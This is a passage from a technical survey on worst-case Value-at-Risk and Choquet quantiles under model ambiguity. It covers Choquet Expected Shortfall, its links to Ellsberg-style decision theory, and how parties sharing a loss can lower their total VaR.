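For a non-negative loss, VaR at level t is the length of the set of x ≥ 0 where w(X > x) > t. At a given x, the share of levels t between 0 and α that satisfy this inequality is w(X > x)/α, capped at 1. Integrating this share over x gives the result. In the example at α = 0.05, the capped curve under v has height 1 from 0 to 20 and height 0.8 from 20 to 100, so its area is 20 + 64 = 84.

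Rockafellar and Uryasev had shown that ordinary ES is the minimum of a simple function. Liu and colleagues prove the same for a capacity:

ES_α^w(X) = min over x of { x + (1/α) ∫ max(X − x, 0) dw }.

The minimum occurs at the Choquet quantile, or anywhere between the lower and upper quantiles if they differ, because the function's slope is 1 − w(X > x)/α, which is negative while w(X > x) is above α and positive once it is below. Under v at α = 0.05, the function equals 100 at x = 0, 90 at x = 10, 84 at x = 20 and 100 at x = 100. One minimisation therefore gives both the worst-case VaR of 20 and the Choquet ES of 84. If w is submodular, the function is jointly convex in x and the portfolio weights, so an investor can minimise Choquet ES without the search over negligible events that VaR requires.

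A risk measure is coherent if it never falls when losses rise, increases by c when a sure loss of c is added, scales with the size of the position, and is never larger for a combined position than the sum of its values for the parts. All Choquet integrals have the first three properties. Choquet ES has the fourth, and is therefore coherent, if and only if w_α is submodular. If w is submodular, then so is w_α at every level α. The converse holds when the levels include α = 1, because w₁ = w.

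At a single level, w_α can be submodular even if w is not. With the two models that each give probability one half to each of two scenarios, every possible event has upper probability at least one half. Choquet ES is therefore coherent for α up to one half, where it equals the maximum loss over the four scenarios, but not for any larger α below 1.

If Choquet ES is coherent and w is continuous, it is also a worst-case mean:

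ES_α^w(X) = sup{ E_Q[X] : Q(A) ≤ w(A)/α for every event A }.

In the example, the probability that assigns 0.8 to the loss of 100 and 0.2 to the loss of 20 attains the supremum, with a mean loss of 84.

For a submodular v on a finite list of scenarios, Choquet ES also equals the worst-case ES over all probabilities that v dominates. Under the model constructed in the proof of Schmeidler's theorem, the loss has the same exceedance curve as under v, and therefore the same ES.

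### Losses that move together

Under a single model, ES is additive for losses that rise and fall together. Wang and Ziegel show that worst-case VaR keeps this property but worst-case ES does not. Their counterexample has two 0–1 losses on nested events, with a different worst model for each. The four-scenario example has a similar pair. One position loses 20 if X is at least 20, and the other loses 20 if X is 100. Their ES at 0.05 is as follows.

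| | P1 | P2 | Worst-case ES | Choquet ES under v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First position | 20 | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| Second position | 12 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Both together | 32 | 32 | 32 | 36 |

P1 is worse for the first position and P2 for the second. The worst-case ES of the pair is 4 less than the sum of the two positions' worst-case ES values, although neither position offsets the other in any scenario. The worst-case VaRs of the two positions are 20 and 0, and the worst-case VaR of the pair is 20.

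Whether the reduction is justified depends on the ambiguity set. If P1 and P2 are the only possible models, the separate figures of 20 and 16 cannot both be correct, and 36 overstates the risk. If P3 is also possible, the ES of the pair can be 36.

The Basel rule based on the worst twelve months uses a worst-case ES, so it can give the same kind of reduction when two positions have different worst years. Worst-case ES also has the practical advantage that it can vary less over time. In Wang and Ziegel's data for a US and a German stock portfolio, the worst-case ES over past one-year windows stayed between 6% and 9% of portfolio value. ES estimated from the latest year alone ranged from 2% to 9% and was low just before the 2007 financial crisis.

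The worst-case ES can also be lower than the ES under an average of the same models. If an analyst gives P1 a weight of 1/4 and P2 a weight of 3/4, the ES of the pair of positions is 35, compared with 32 under either model alone. Averaging increases ES here because P1 gives the event "X is at least 20" a probability of 0.08, and the part of that probability above 0.05 does not affect ES at 0.05 under P1. In the average, this excess helps raise the event's probability from 0.04 under P2 to 0.05, while the probability of the loss of 100 falls only from 0.04 to 0.0375.

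Wang and Ziegel give another example, in which two equally likely states of the economy each have an ES of 1 at level 1/2, but the overall ES is 1.25. They report that such reversals hardly ever occurred in their data. Such reversals cannot occur for worst-case VaR or for Choquet ES under v, because an averaged probability never exceeds the upper probability.

Choquet ES has a different weakness, because it can penalise diversification when v is not submodular. Suppose each of two bonds defaults with probability 0.02, with a loss of 100. Under one model they never default together, and under the other they always do. At α = 0.05, each bond has an ES of 40 and the two together have an ES of 80 under both models, so the worst-case ES, which is always coherent, is 80. But the upper probability is 0.04 for at least one default and 0.02 for two defaults, so the Choquet ES is 80 + 40 = 120.

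Wang and Ziegel also propose a measure that, for any finite set of models, is both coherent and additive for losses that move together. It takes one independent draw of the loss from each model and computes the ES of the largest draw. For X in the four-scenario example, the larger of the two draws is 100 with probability 1 − 0.97 × 0.96 = 0.0688. This exceeds 0.05, so the measure is 100, compared with a worst-case ES of 82 and a Choquet ES of 84. As the number of models grows, the measure approaches the largest loss possible under any of them, and Wang and Ziegel warn that it may then be uninformative.

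## What does the equivalence say about decisions under ambiguity?

In the 1980s economists developed two theories of choice. In one, a person judges each option by its worst case over a set of models. In the other, a person holds a single non-additive belief. For expected utility, the two theories overlap only in part. For quantiles, anyone who takes the worst case over a set of models makes exactly the same choices as someone with a suitable non-additive belief, even though the two seem to think differently.

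### Many priors or one non-additive belief

The theory of many priors comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a 1986 working paper published in a journal in 1989. They begin with one of Ellsberg's experiments. Urn A contains 50 black and 50 red balls, and urn B contains 100 balls, each black or red, in unknown proportions. A subject wins $100 for correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn at random. People often have no preference between the colours in either urn but would rather bet on urn A. No single probability explains this, because black and red from urn B would each need a probability below one half.

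Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that the subject knows too little about urn B to form one prior, so considers a set of priors and evaluates each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set. In terms of losses, this is the worst-case mean. They derive the rule from axioms about preferences, and two of these set their theory apart. Both concern mixtures, in which a lottery such as a coin toss decides which of two bets applies:

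- Certainty independence: mixing two bets with the same sure outcome, in the same proportions, does not change which of them is better.
- Uncertainty aversion: if a person is indifferent between two bets, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

Tossing a coin to decide whether to bet on black or red in urn B wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains, so an uncertainty-averse person may strictly prefer it to betting on either colour directly. The axioms and four more familiar conditions all hold exactly when the person maximises the lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of priors. The person's choices determine this set uniquely.

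Schmeidler kept a single belief but let it be non-additive. Someone might assign a capacity of 0.4 each to drawing black and drawing red from urn B, leaving 0.2 unassigned. His theory applies the usual independence condition only to acts whose payoffs rise and fall together, and the person then ranks acts by a Choquet integral of utility.

The two theories can agree completely about urn B. If the priors put the share of black balls anywhere between 40% and 60%, the lowest probability of each colour is 0.4. Gilboa and Schmeidler explain that the theories coincide when the capacity is convex (equivalently, the upper probability is submodular) and the set contains every prior consistent with the capacity. Either condition can fail, and the four-scenario example violates the second. Schmeidler's theory allows a person to give each colour a capacity of 0.6 and so prefer urn B. No set of priors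 evaluated by its worst case can produce that preference, because the lowest probabilities of an event and its complement never sum to more than 1.

When quantiles replace expected utility, the equivalence holds without either condition, so the theory of many priors becomes a special case of the theory of one non-additive belief. The second theory is strictly more general, because some quantiles under a capacity, such as the smallest possible loss, are not worst-case VaRs at small α.

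### Quantile decision makers

A quantile maximiser ranks prospects by a fixed quantile of the payoff, such as the median, whereas an expected-utility maximiser uses the mean. Manski (1986), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, studied this behaviour as "quantile utility". Rescaling utility by an increasing function does not change its predictions. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, gave axioms for it. Her level τ refers to payoffs, so a decision maker with a small τ judges a prospect by its bad outcomes. In terms of losses, the decision maker minimises the upper quantile at level τ, so τ corresponds to α except at ties. At τ = 0 the decision maker maximises the lowest possible payoff, and at τ = 1 the highest.

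Since rescaling utility has no effect, the level expresses the attitude to risk, which the curvature of utility cannot do. According to de Castro and Galvao (2022), in *Static and dynamic quantile preferences*, the level captures this attitude completely, whereas expected utility generally needs a whole function. For example, suppose a loss of 100 has probability 0.04 and full cover costs its expected value, 4. Every expected-utility maximiser with a concave utility function buys the cover. A person who minimises VaR at level 0.05 evaluates the uninsured loss at 0 and the premium at 4, and declines. At level 0.03 the uninsured loss has a VaR of 100, so the person buys. Rostek similarly predicts that, for prescription-drug plans in the United States, only people with τ = 0 would insure fully even at fair prices, and some would not insure at all.

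One of Rostek's axioms, Comparative Probability, makes beliefs additive. Suppose a person prefers getting the better of two prizes on event E and the worse on event F to the reverse. The axiom forbids this preference from strictly reversing when the prizes outside E and F change. Without it, the remaining axioms describe a quantile maximiser whose belief is a capacity.

A worst-case VaR can violate this axiom even at a single level. Suppose again that two coins are both fair but their dependence is unknown, with α = 1/2. A contract loses 1 if the coins land heads-heads, and the evaluator must add the same loss on either heads-tails or tails-tails. With heads-tails added, the contract loses when the first coin lands heads, which has probability 1/2, so its worst-case VaR is 0. With tails-tails added, it loses when the coins agree, which could be certain, so its worst-case VaR is 1. The evaluator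 therefore chooses heads-tails. If the contract instead starts with a loss on tails-heads, the evaluator chooses tails-tails, because the contract then loses when the first coin lands tails, whereas adding heads-tails would make it lose whenever the coins differ.

Decisions over time raise another difficulty, because VaR calculated in stages can differ from VaR calculated all at once. Suppose there is a 4% chance of a loss of 1 in the first year and, failing that, a 4% chance of the same loss in the second. The overall chance is 7.84%, so VaR at level 0.05 is 1. But an evaluator who works backwards finds that VaR after the first year will be 1 with probability 0.04 and 0 otherwise, and the VaR of that is 0. Means do not have this problem, because the mean of the later mean is the overall mean. *Dynamic Quantile Models of Rational Behavior* (de Castro and Galvao, 2019) builds a model of repeated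 decisions even though quantiles do not follow such a rule. De Castro and Galvao claim, as one advantage, that the model separates aversion to risk from willingness to shift consumption over time.

Rostek points out that practitioners usually maximise a mean and use VaR to restrict the available choices, so a bank with a VaR limit need not be maximising a quantile. The equivalence applies to such limits too.

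### Ellsberg's three-colour urn

Another of Ellsberg's experiments uses one urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". With a single probability, the first preference requires red to be more likely than black, and the second requires the opposite.

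The loss is 1 when a bet fails and 0 when it succeeds. The ambiguity set contains one model for each possible number of black balls, from 0 to 60. The last column of the table uses the function Λ(x) = x, kept between 0.01 and 0.99.

| Bet | Upper probability of losing | Worst-case VaR, α from 1/3 to below 2/3 | Worst-case VaR, α from 2/3 to below 1 | Worst-case ΛVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2/3 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
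| Black | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Red or yellow | 2/3 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |

A person who minimises worst-case VaR strictly prefers red to black only if α is at least 2/3, and strictly prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" only if α is at least 1/3 and below 2/3. No single α gives both preferences. Below 1/3, all four bets have a VaR of 1, so someone who uses a regulatory level such as 0.05 is indifferent among them.

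Changing the ambiguity set, or using a capacity that does not come from one, would not help. Rostek shows that, to a quantile maximiser, every bet is as good as either a certain win or a certain loss. If the bet on red is strictly better than the bet on black, it must be as good as a certain win. The bet on "red or yellow" wins whenever the bet on red does, so it must also be as good as a certain win, and no bet can be strictly better.

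An observer could explain all of the evaluator's choices on the urn with a single probability distribution. For α between 1/3 and 2/3, the evaluator acts like someone who gives red, black and yellow probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 and has a tolerance of 0.3. For higher α, probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 with a tolerance of 0.5 produce the same choices. Both distributions contradict the known number of red balls, but an observer cannot detect this from bets on the urn at one level. The observer can detect a non-additive belief in the example with two coins, so the failure on Ellsberg's urn does not mean that quantile maximisers are insensitive to ambiguity.

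ΛVaR allows more than two classes. If a bet's upper probability of losing is p, a level x between 0 and 1 becomes acceptable once Λ(x) reaches p. With Λ(x) = x, three of the bets therefore score p. The bet on black has p = 1, which exceeds Λ(x) at every level x below 1, so it scores 1. Lower scores are better, so the scores of 2/3, 1, 1/3 and 2/3 give both of Ellsberg's preferences. Because Λ is increasing, the worst case over the 61 models gives the same scores as the single capacity v.

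A function with one jump is enough. If Λ equals 0.4 for losses below 0.5 and 0.7 for losses of 0.5 or more, the scores are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0.5. A constant α would have to lie in two ranges at once, and each of the tolerated probabilities, 0.4 and 0.7, lies in one of them. A decreasing Λ cannot work, because an event that is not negligible at a loss of 0 remains so at every level up to 1, so every bet scores 0 or 1, as under an ordinary quantile.

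The result depends on the stake. If a failed bet costs s instead of 1, the function Λ(x) = x gives both preferences only when s is above 2/3. For s between 1/3 and 2/3, the person still prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" but is indifferent between red and black, which both score s. For smaller stakes, all four bets score s. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory with a loss proportional to the stake, Ellsberg's preferences appear at every stake, so the difference between the theories is testable.

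The two rules can also disagree when the stake is 1. On 0–1 losses, the worst-case mean is the upper probability of losing, so it gives the same four scores. But splitting the stake equally between black and yellow loses 1 if the ball is red and 0.5 otherwise, so the mean loss is 2/3 under every model. The worst-case mean ranks this split equal to a bet on red. The ΛVaR evaluator strictly prefers the split, because its worst-case ΛVaR is 0.5.

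### What choices can reveal

When v is an increasing transform of one probability, v(A) = g(P(A)), the worst-case VaR at level α equals the VaR under P at the stricter level g⁻¹(α). Two people with different views can therefore make the same choices. Suppose one trusts P and tolerates a probability of 0.025, while the other tolerates 0.05 but thinks any event could be up to twice as likely as P implies. They compute the same VaR for every position, and both buy the insurance against the loss of 100. The first is cautious about a known probability of 0.04, while the second buys because the probability could be 0.08.

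Formal definitions of ambiguity attitudes do not distinguish these two people either. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) defines one preference as more ambiguity-averse than another if it favours a sure outcome over an uncertain act whenever the other does. By this definition, a person who uses VaR at 0.025 under P is more ambiguity-averse than one who uses VaR at 0.05 under P, although neither doubts P. The paper also defines a preference as probabilistically sophisticated if it ranks acts only by their distributions under some probability. The person who doubts P meets this condition, because v(A) depends only on P(A).

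In *Pessimistic portfolio allocation and Choquet expected utility*, Bassett, Koenker and Kordas use Choquet expectations to describe investors who give extra weight to the least favourable outcomes. Their theory covers choices in which the odds are known, so a non-additive capacity is not by itself evidence of ambiguity.

To tell whether an evaluator doubts P or is just stricter, an observer needs events whose odds the evaluator regards as known. Suppose the evaluator who doubts P trusts a lottery machine with 20 equally likely numbers. Each number has probability 0.05, so each is negligible. Suppose also that the possible market outcomes are divided into 39 events that are equally likely under P. Each has an upper probability of 2/39, or about 0.051, so none is negligible. A single probability with tolerance t would have to give each lottery number at most t, which requires t to be at least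 1/20, and each market event more than t, which requires t to be below 1/39. No such t exists, so neither a stricter level nor a different single probability can reproduce this evaluator's judgments. Someone who trusts P as much as the machine would treat a market event and a lottery event of equal probability alike.

New data would be harder to use as evidence. They might convince the second person that P is accurate, returning that person's level to 0.05, while the first person's stayed at 0.025. But the data might also change P, and the observer would have to know how each person learns.

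With ΛVaR, preferences over bets on the three-colour urn can be enough to reveal ambiguity. If v were an increasing transform of one probability Q, preferring red to black would require Q(red) > Q(black), and preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" would require Q(black) > Q(red). A person with both preferences therefore cannot be probabilistically sophisticated, whatever their Λ.

Even if we know that a person decides by worst cases, their choices may not reveal their set of priors. Worst-case expected values determine the set in Gilboa and Schmeidler's model, but worst-case VaRs at all levels determine only the capacity v, and those at one level determine only which events are negligible. Rostek proposed, as future work, a theory in which a quantile maximiser's choices determine a set of priors. Because of the equivalence, such a theory could not pick out one set from choices at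 one level if other sets had the same negligible events, unless it used other information or chose a set by convention.

### Arguments about the worst case

The main argument for worst-case VaR is that it gives protection under every model in the set. This argument suits a regulator, who can want a guarantee without having a view on how people choose. Liu and colleagues also appeal to regulatory practice and to the consistency of worst-case risk measures with Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory. The Basel rules only partly support the appeal to regulatory practice, since most of their worst cases do not involve VaR.

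The appeal to Gilboa and Schmeidler also only partly succeeds, because their axioms justify worst-case means. Worst-case VaR satisfies uncertainty aversion. If neither of two positions exceeds c with probability above α under any model, then neither does a coin toss between them. But it violates certainty independence, even with one model. At α = 0.05, a loss of 1 with probability 0.04 is strictly better than the same loss with probability 0.06. Mixing each position evenly with no loss lowers the probabilities to 0.02 and 0.03, so both have a VaR of 0.

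Uncertainty aversion is also weaker here than it sounds. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) interprets the axiom as a preference for diversification. If the loss is proportional to money, tossing a coin between two positions is equivalent to holding half of each for means, but not for quantiles. In the three-colour urn at α = 0.7, the bet on red and the opposite bet on "black or yellow" both have a worst-case VaR of 0. A coin toss between them also has a worst-case VaR of 0, since it loses with probability one half. Holding half of each removes all uncertainty, but the evaluator rejects it because it guarantees a loss of 0.5 and so has a worst-case VaR of 0.5.

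A common objection to worst-case rules is that one extreme case decides everything. Rostek describes the criticism that people who maximise their lowest possible payoff would never invest or drive. Worst-case VaR is less extreme because it disregards outcomes that are unlikely under every model. It still takes every model into account, so in the four-scenario example, a third analyst who is certain of the loss of 100 would determine the result.

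One reply is to exclude such a model from the set. Another is to relax the rule and take, for example, the median of the three analysts' VaRs. At α = 0.05 these are 20, 10 and 100, so the result is 20. This rule is still a quantile under a single capacity, which gives each event the median of its three probabilities. A level is acceptable under that capacity exactly when at least two analysts accept it. The capacity is not an upper probability because it is not subadditive. It gives "loss 10" a value of 0.02, "loss 20" a value of 0 and "loss 10 or 20" a value of 0.06. The same construction works for any number of analysts and any required majority. It can also weight the analysts by credibility, but the evaluator must then defend the weights, and the worst-case rule was meant to avoid that.

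Another objection is that worst-case VaR ignores the size of losses beyond it. Liu and colleagues accept this. In their account, allowing for ambiguity can change only the level beyond which the evaluator ignores the tail, so it does not fix VaR's main defect, which has practical consequences when several parties divide a loss. Rostek defends quantiles in general by arguing that ignoring the tail makes a decision robust. Quantiles exist even when the mean is infinite, and they apply to outcomes such as grades or careers, which have an order but no natural distances. She also warns against using them where the spread of outcomes matters, as it does for bank capital, because a loss of 1,000 does more damage than a loss of 100. Her defence therefore gives little support to worst-case VaR in its main application.

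People also sometimes favour ambiguity when they feel competent, as the experiments that Han and Liu cite show. This counts against the worst case as a description of behaviour, but it does not show that a regulator should be less cautious. The best case does not fully describe behaviour either, because a person who always took the best case would never show Ellsberg's preferences.

A mixed rule gives the worst case a weight k and the best case a weight 1 − k. Economists call it α-maxmin, where α is the weight and not a probability level. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) chooses this rule over other theories of ambiguity because the rule uses the ambiguity set directly, without a prior or a penalty function over the models. With expected losses on the three-colour urn, the four bets score 2/3, (1 + 2k)/3, 1/3 and 2k/3, in the order of the table, so the rule gives Ellsberg's preferences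 when k is above 1/2 and the opposite ones when k is below it.

With VaR and α between 1/3 and 2/3, the same mixture gives scores of 1 for red, k for black, 0 for "black or yellow" and k for "red or yellow". For every k strictly between 0 and 1, the person then seeks ambiguity by preferring black to red, but avoids it by preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". The mixture is also no longer a quantile under any capacity, because it gives some 0–1 losses a value strictly between 0 and 1.

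Mixing probabilities instead of VaRs avoids this. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2020) describes a person as two selves, one averse to uncertainty and one attracted to it. Each chooses a prior from the set, and the person evaluates the act under a weighted average of the two priors. We can apply this game to VaR with a finite set of models, letting the cautious self, with weight k, try to raise VaR and the optimistic self try to lower it. At each level x, the cautious self can push the probability of a larger loss up to v(X > x), and the optimistic self can push it down to u(X > x). The outcome is therefore the quantile under the capacity

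w(A) = k v(A) + (1 − k) u(A),

whichever self moves first. In the four-scenario example at α = 0.05, a loss above 10 has w = 0.04 + 0.04k, so the evaluation is 10 for k up to 0.25 and 20 for larger k.

Like any quantile, this rule cannot produce both of Ellsberg's preferences at a single level. Combined with Λ(x) = x, the capacity w gives bets on the urn the same scores as the mixture of expected losses, except that scores above 0.99 become 1 and scores of 0.01 or less become 0. A person then has Ellsberg's preferences if k is above 1/2 and the opposite preferences if k is below 1/2.

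## What happens when several parties with worst-case VaRs share a loss?

A worst-case VaR ignores events that are unlikely under every model, however large the loss. When several parties divide a loss, each party's VaR can ignore a different event, so a suitable division lowers their total VaR without reducing the loss. The equivalence between worst-case VaRs and quantiles under a capacity shows how far the total can fall.

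### The smallest total

Suppose that n parties must divide a loss X into shares X₁, …, Xₙ that add up to X in every outcome. Party i has its own ambiguity set and level αᵢ, and Rᵢ(Xᵢ) is the worst-case VaR of its share. The smallest possible total,

inf{ R₁(X₁) + … + Rₙ(Xₙ) : X₁ + … + Xₙ = X },

is the inf-convolution of the parties' rules. Embrechts, Liu and Wang (2017), in *Quantile-based Risk Sharing*, give the example of a holding company that redistributes a loss among subsidiaries in different countries, each with its own regulator. The inf-convolution is then the least capital that the company can hold. A sure payment from one party to another does not change the total, because it raises one VaR and lowers the other by the same amount. For this reason, an allocation has the smallest total exactly when it is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no party can lower its VaR without raising another's.

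Liu and colleagues prove that the smallest total is again a Choquet quantile of X. An event is negligible for the group if it is a union of n events, one for each party, each negligible for its own party. The smallest total is the infimum of the levels x for which "X exceeds x" is negligible for the group.

To see that no division can do better, let rᵢ be the worst-case VaR of Xᵢ. If X exceeds r₁ + … + rₙ, then at least one share Xᵢ exceeds rᵢ, which is a negligible event for party i. The event "X exceeds r₁ + … + rₙ" therefore lies inside a union of events that are each negligible for one party, so it is negligible for the group.

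Conversely, suppose that "X exceeds x" is negligible for the group. We can then divide all the outcomes into disjoint events A₁, …, Aₙ so that the part of Aᵢ on which X exceeds x is negligible for party i. The allocation is

Xᵢ = x/n + (X − x) × (1 on Aᵢ, otherwise 0).

Each party takes x/n, and party i also takes X − x on Aᵢ. Its share can exceed x/n only on Aᵢ, which it disregards, so its worst-case VaR is at most x/n, and the sum of the parties' worst-case VaRs is at most x.

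If the sure event is negligible for the group, this construction works for every x. The parties can then push their total below any number, so no optimal allocation exists.

### Two firms in the four-scenario example

Suppose two firms share the loss of 0, 10, 20 or 100. Both use P1 and P2 and the level 0.05, so each regards only "loss 20" and "loss 100" as negligible. A firm that took the whole loss would have a worst-case VaR of 20. If they split it equally, each has a worst-case VaR of 10.

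The event "loss 20 or 100" is not negligible for either firm, but it is negligible for the two together, so the smallest total is 10. The firms reach this total by splitting the first 10 of the loss equally. Firm 1 takes the excess over 10 in the worst scenario, and firm 2 takes it in the third scenario.

| Division | Firm 1's losses | Firm 2's losses | Total worst-case VaR | Total worst-case ES |
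|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal halves | 0, 5, 10, 50 | 0, 5, 10, 50 | 20 | 82 |
| Smallest total VaR | 0, 5, 5, 95 | 0, 5, 15, 5 | 10 | 92 |

The total VaR halves, although the firms still lose 100 between them in the worst scenario. Worst-case ES ranks the two divisions in the opposite order. It is coherent, so no division of X can bring the total worst-case ES below 82, which is its value for X.

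Adding more firms of the same kind could not reduce the total VaR below 10, because "loss 10" has upper probability 0.06 and none of them could disregard it. If the firms instead toss a fair coin, and firm 1 bears the whole loss on heads and firm 2 on tails, each has a loss with probability 0.05 under both models. Both worst-case VaRs are then 0, although the expected total loss is still 4.2 or 4.6.

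Disagreement between the firms also helps them. In *Quantile-based risk sharing with heterogeneous beliefs*, Embrechts, Liu and colleagues (2018) study parties that each trust a single model of their own. Suppose firm 1 trusts P1 and firm 2 trusts P2. Firm 1 can take the losses of 10 and 100, which have a combined probability of 0.05 under P1, and firm 2 can take the loss of 20, which is impossible under P2. The total VaR is then 0 without a coin, although both firms put the chance of a loss at 0.10. The same division minimizes total ES, but that total is 64.

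In the 2018 paper, the allocations for VaR and ES have the same general form. Embrechts and colleagues gave the best events explicitly for ES but knew of no efficient way to find them for VaR.

### When the levels add up

With one model and no ambiguity, the smallest total has a simple formula. If the model is atomless, so that the parties can split events as finely as they like, the smallest total is

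VaR of X at level α₁ + … + αₙ,

provided that the levels add up to less than 1. Embrechts, Liu and Wang give an explicit division for a non-negative loss. The parties cut the tail into slices with probabilities α₁, α₂ and so on. Each party except the last bears the entire loss on its own slice and has a VaR of 0, and the last party bears everything else.

For a standard normal loss X, one firm at level 0.01 has a VaR of 2.33. If five subsidiaries at the same level divide the loss, the sum of their VaRs can be as low as 1.64, and with fifty it can be as low as 0. If the parties use ES instead, the smallest total is the ES of X at the largest of their levels, so dividing the loss among subsidiaries that all use the same level does not reduce the total.

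For some ambiguity sets, the problem reduces to this formula. If every party's set is a divergence ball around the same atomless model P, worst-case VaR is an ordinary VaR at a stricter level, and Liu and Schied add up the stricter levels. For example, a limit of 2 on the density relative to P halves the level from 0.05 to 0.025. Two parties with this set can reduce their total for a standard normal loss to 1.645, the VaR of a single firm that trusts P. With the chi-squared ball of radius 0.1, one party has a worst-case VaR of 2.21, but four parties can reach a total of 1.61.

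Liu, Mao and Wang point out that the smallest total need not be a worst-case VaR. With finitely many scenarios, it is a worst-case VaR at some level, as every Choquet quantile is, but with infinitely many outcomes it may not be one at any level. For example, suppose the outcome is either "no loss" or a point on a circle of circumference 1, and fix an irrational step length. For each point, the ambiguity set contains a model that gives probability 0.05 to that point, 0.05 to the point one step further around the circle, and 0.90 to no loss. At level 0.05, an event on the circle is negligible if it contains no two points one step apart.

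Two parties with this set can together disregard all of the circle except an arc, however short. A walk round the circle in these steps keeps returning to the arc, and between visits the parties can take alternate points. They cannot disregard the whole circle, because one party's points would then have to form an event that a double step leaves unchanged. Every such event covers almost none or almost all of the circle, whereas each party would need to cover half.

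A worst-case VaR cannot behave in this way. Suppose a sequence of arcs shrinks to the empty set, and removing any arc in the sequence from the circle leaves a set with probability at most β under every model. Then the whole circle also has probability at most β under every model.

### Why ambiguity does not cure the neglect of large losses

Adding models to a party's ambiguity set can leave fewer events negligible, which sometimes rules out a particular division of the loss. For example, at level 0.045 in the four-scenario example, "loss 20" is no longer negligible for the two firms, and their smallest total is 20, the same as for one firm alone.

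But a loss on an event that a party may still ignore has no effect on that party's worst-case VaR, whatever its size. If the worst loss rises from 100 to 1,000, firm 1's share of it in the optimal division at level 0.05 rises from 95 to 995, and the total worst-case VaR stays at 10. The worst-case ES of X rises from 82 to 802. Parties who minimise worst-case VaR therefore still have an incentive to concentrate large losses on events they can ignore.

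Such divisions can reduce the total VaR by more when the level is higher. For a standard normal loss under one model, four parties with the same level can reduce the total from 2.33 to 1.75 at level 0.01, from 1.645 to 0.84 at level 0.05 and from 1.28 to 0.25 at level 0.10. Much of this reduction remains under ambiguity. If the parties also consider every model that makes no event more than twice as likely as it is under the normal model, they can still reduce the total worst-case VaR at level 0.05 from 1.96 to 1.28.

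A regulator who applies worst-case VaR to each subsidiary separately therefore has no guarantee about the group. Computing a single worst-case VaR for the consolidated loss avoids this problem within one company, but not among separate companies that trade risks with each other. Embrechts, Liu and Wang conclude that where regulation relies on VaR, some restriction on risk sharing is important for the whole economy.

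### Fragile divisions and missing prices

The optimal divisions are also very sensitive to errors. Suppose two firms at level 0.05 share a standard normal loss. Firm 1 takes the excess over 1.28 whenever the loss is above 1.645, and firm 2 takes the rest. Firm 1's VaR is 0, and the two firms' VaRs sum to 1.28. If the actual loss is larger by 0.01 in every outcome, firm 1 has a positive loss with probability 0.051. Its VaR jumps to 0.37 and the sum rises to 1.66, slightly more than the VaR of the whole loss for a single firm.

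*Quantile-based Risk Sharing* proves that when the loss distribution is smooth and even one party uses VaR, every optimal allocation abruptly loses its optimality under some arbitrarily small error. If all the parties use ES, a robust optimal allocation exists.

An ambiguity set protects the parties only against the models it contains, and an optimal division can leave no margin for error beyond them. In the four-scenario example, "loss 20" has upper probability exactly 0.05. Adding a third model that gave it probability 0.051 would raise firm 2's VaR from 5 to 15 and the total from 10 to 20.

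Embrechts and colleagues show that if each party minimizes VaR under a single model, the market for these shares has no competitive equilibrium either. At any prices, a party can find a position that pays it more than the position adds to its VaR, and it would want to take that position on an unlimited scale. If each share must lie between 0 and the total loss, an equilibrium can exist, but in the one-model case its price may be zero. This happens when the probability that a loss occurs is at most α₁ + … + αₙ, because every party can then bear its share at a VaR of 0 and will not pay to transfer it.

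### Sharing under Lambda Value-at-Risk

Liu and Schied extend the theorem to ΛVaR under a capacity. An event is negligible for the group at level x if the parties can split x into sure amounts y₁, …, yₙ such that the event is a union of n events, with the i-th negligible for party i at level yᵢ. The smallest total is the infimum of the levels x at which the event that X exceeds x is negligible for the group. An optimal allocation, if one exists, has the same form as before, with yᵢ in place of x/n.

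If the functions Λᵢ are all increasing or all decreasing, the smallest total is itself a ΛVaR under some capacity, with a function that is increasing or decreasing to match. The capacities must be continuous, and decreasing functions must stay above some positive number. The result for increasing functions covers parties who take the worst case over a set of models, because worst-case ΛVaR is a ΛVaR under v when Λ is increasing. The result for decreasing functions applies only to parties who use the capacity directly.

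Liu and Schied leave open whether the smallest total is still a ΛVaR when the functions are not monotone. One difficulty is that for any ΛVaR and any two levels, the negligible events at one level include all those at the other. Unions over different choices of y₁, …, yₙ may not have this property.

The freedom to choose sure amounts can defeat the purpose of Λ. Suppose firm 1's tolerance rises from 0.02 to 0.05 at a loss of 50, while firm 2 has a constant tolerance of 0.05, and both use P1 and P2. Firm 1 is the stricter of the two for small losses. If it took a sure amount below 50, it could disregard nothing, and the total would be at least 20. But firm 2 can pay firm 1 to take the more tolerant position:

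| | Loss 0 | Loss 10 | Loss 20 | Loss 100 | Worst-case ΛVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 140 | 50 |
| Firm 2 | −50 | −40 | −30 | −40 | −40 |

The total is 10, as it would be if both firms had a constant tolerance of 0.05. Liu and Schied's formulas for density bounds generalize this effect. When one party has a constant Λ and the others have increasing ones, the group's tolerance is also constant and equals the sum of the parties' highest tolerances.

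A decreasing Λ does not stop firms from neglecting large losses either. Suppose both firms have a tolerance of 0.05 below 20 and 0.035 from 20 onwards, and evaluate their shares under v. The whole loss has a ΛVaR of 100. With equal halves, each firm has a ΛVaR of 10, because the tolerance at 10 is still 0.05. With the division that gives firm 1 a loss of 95 in the worst scenario, each firm has a ΛVaR of 5. This division lowers the total from 100 to 10, and the stricter tolerance for large losses has no effect.

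### When every share must rise with the loss

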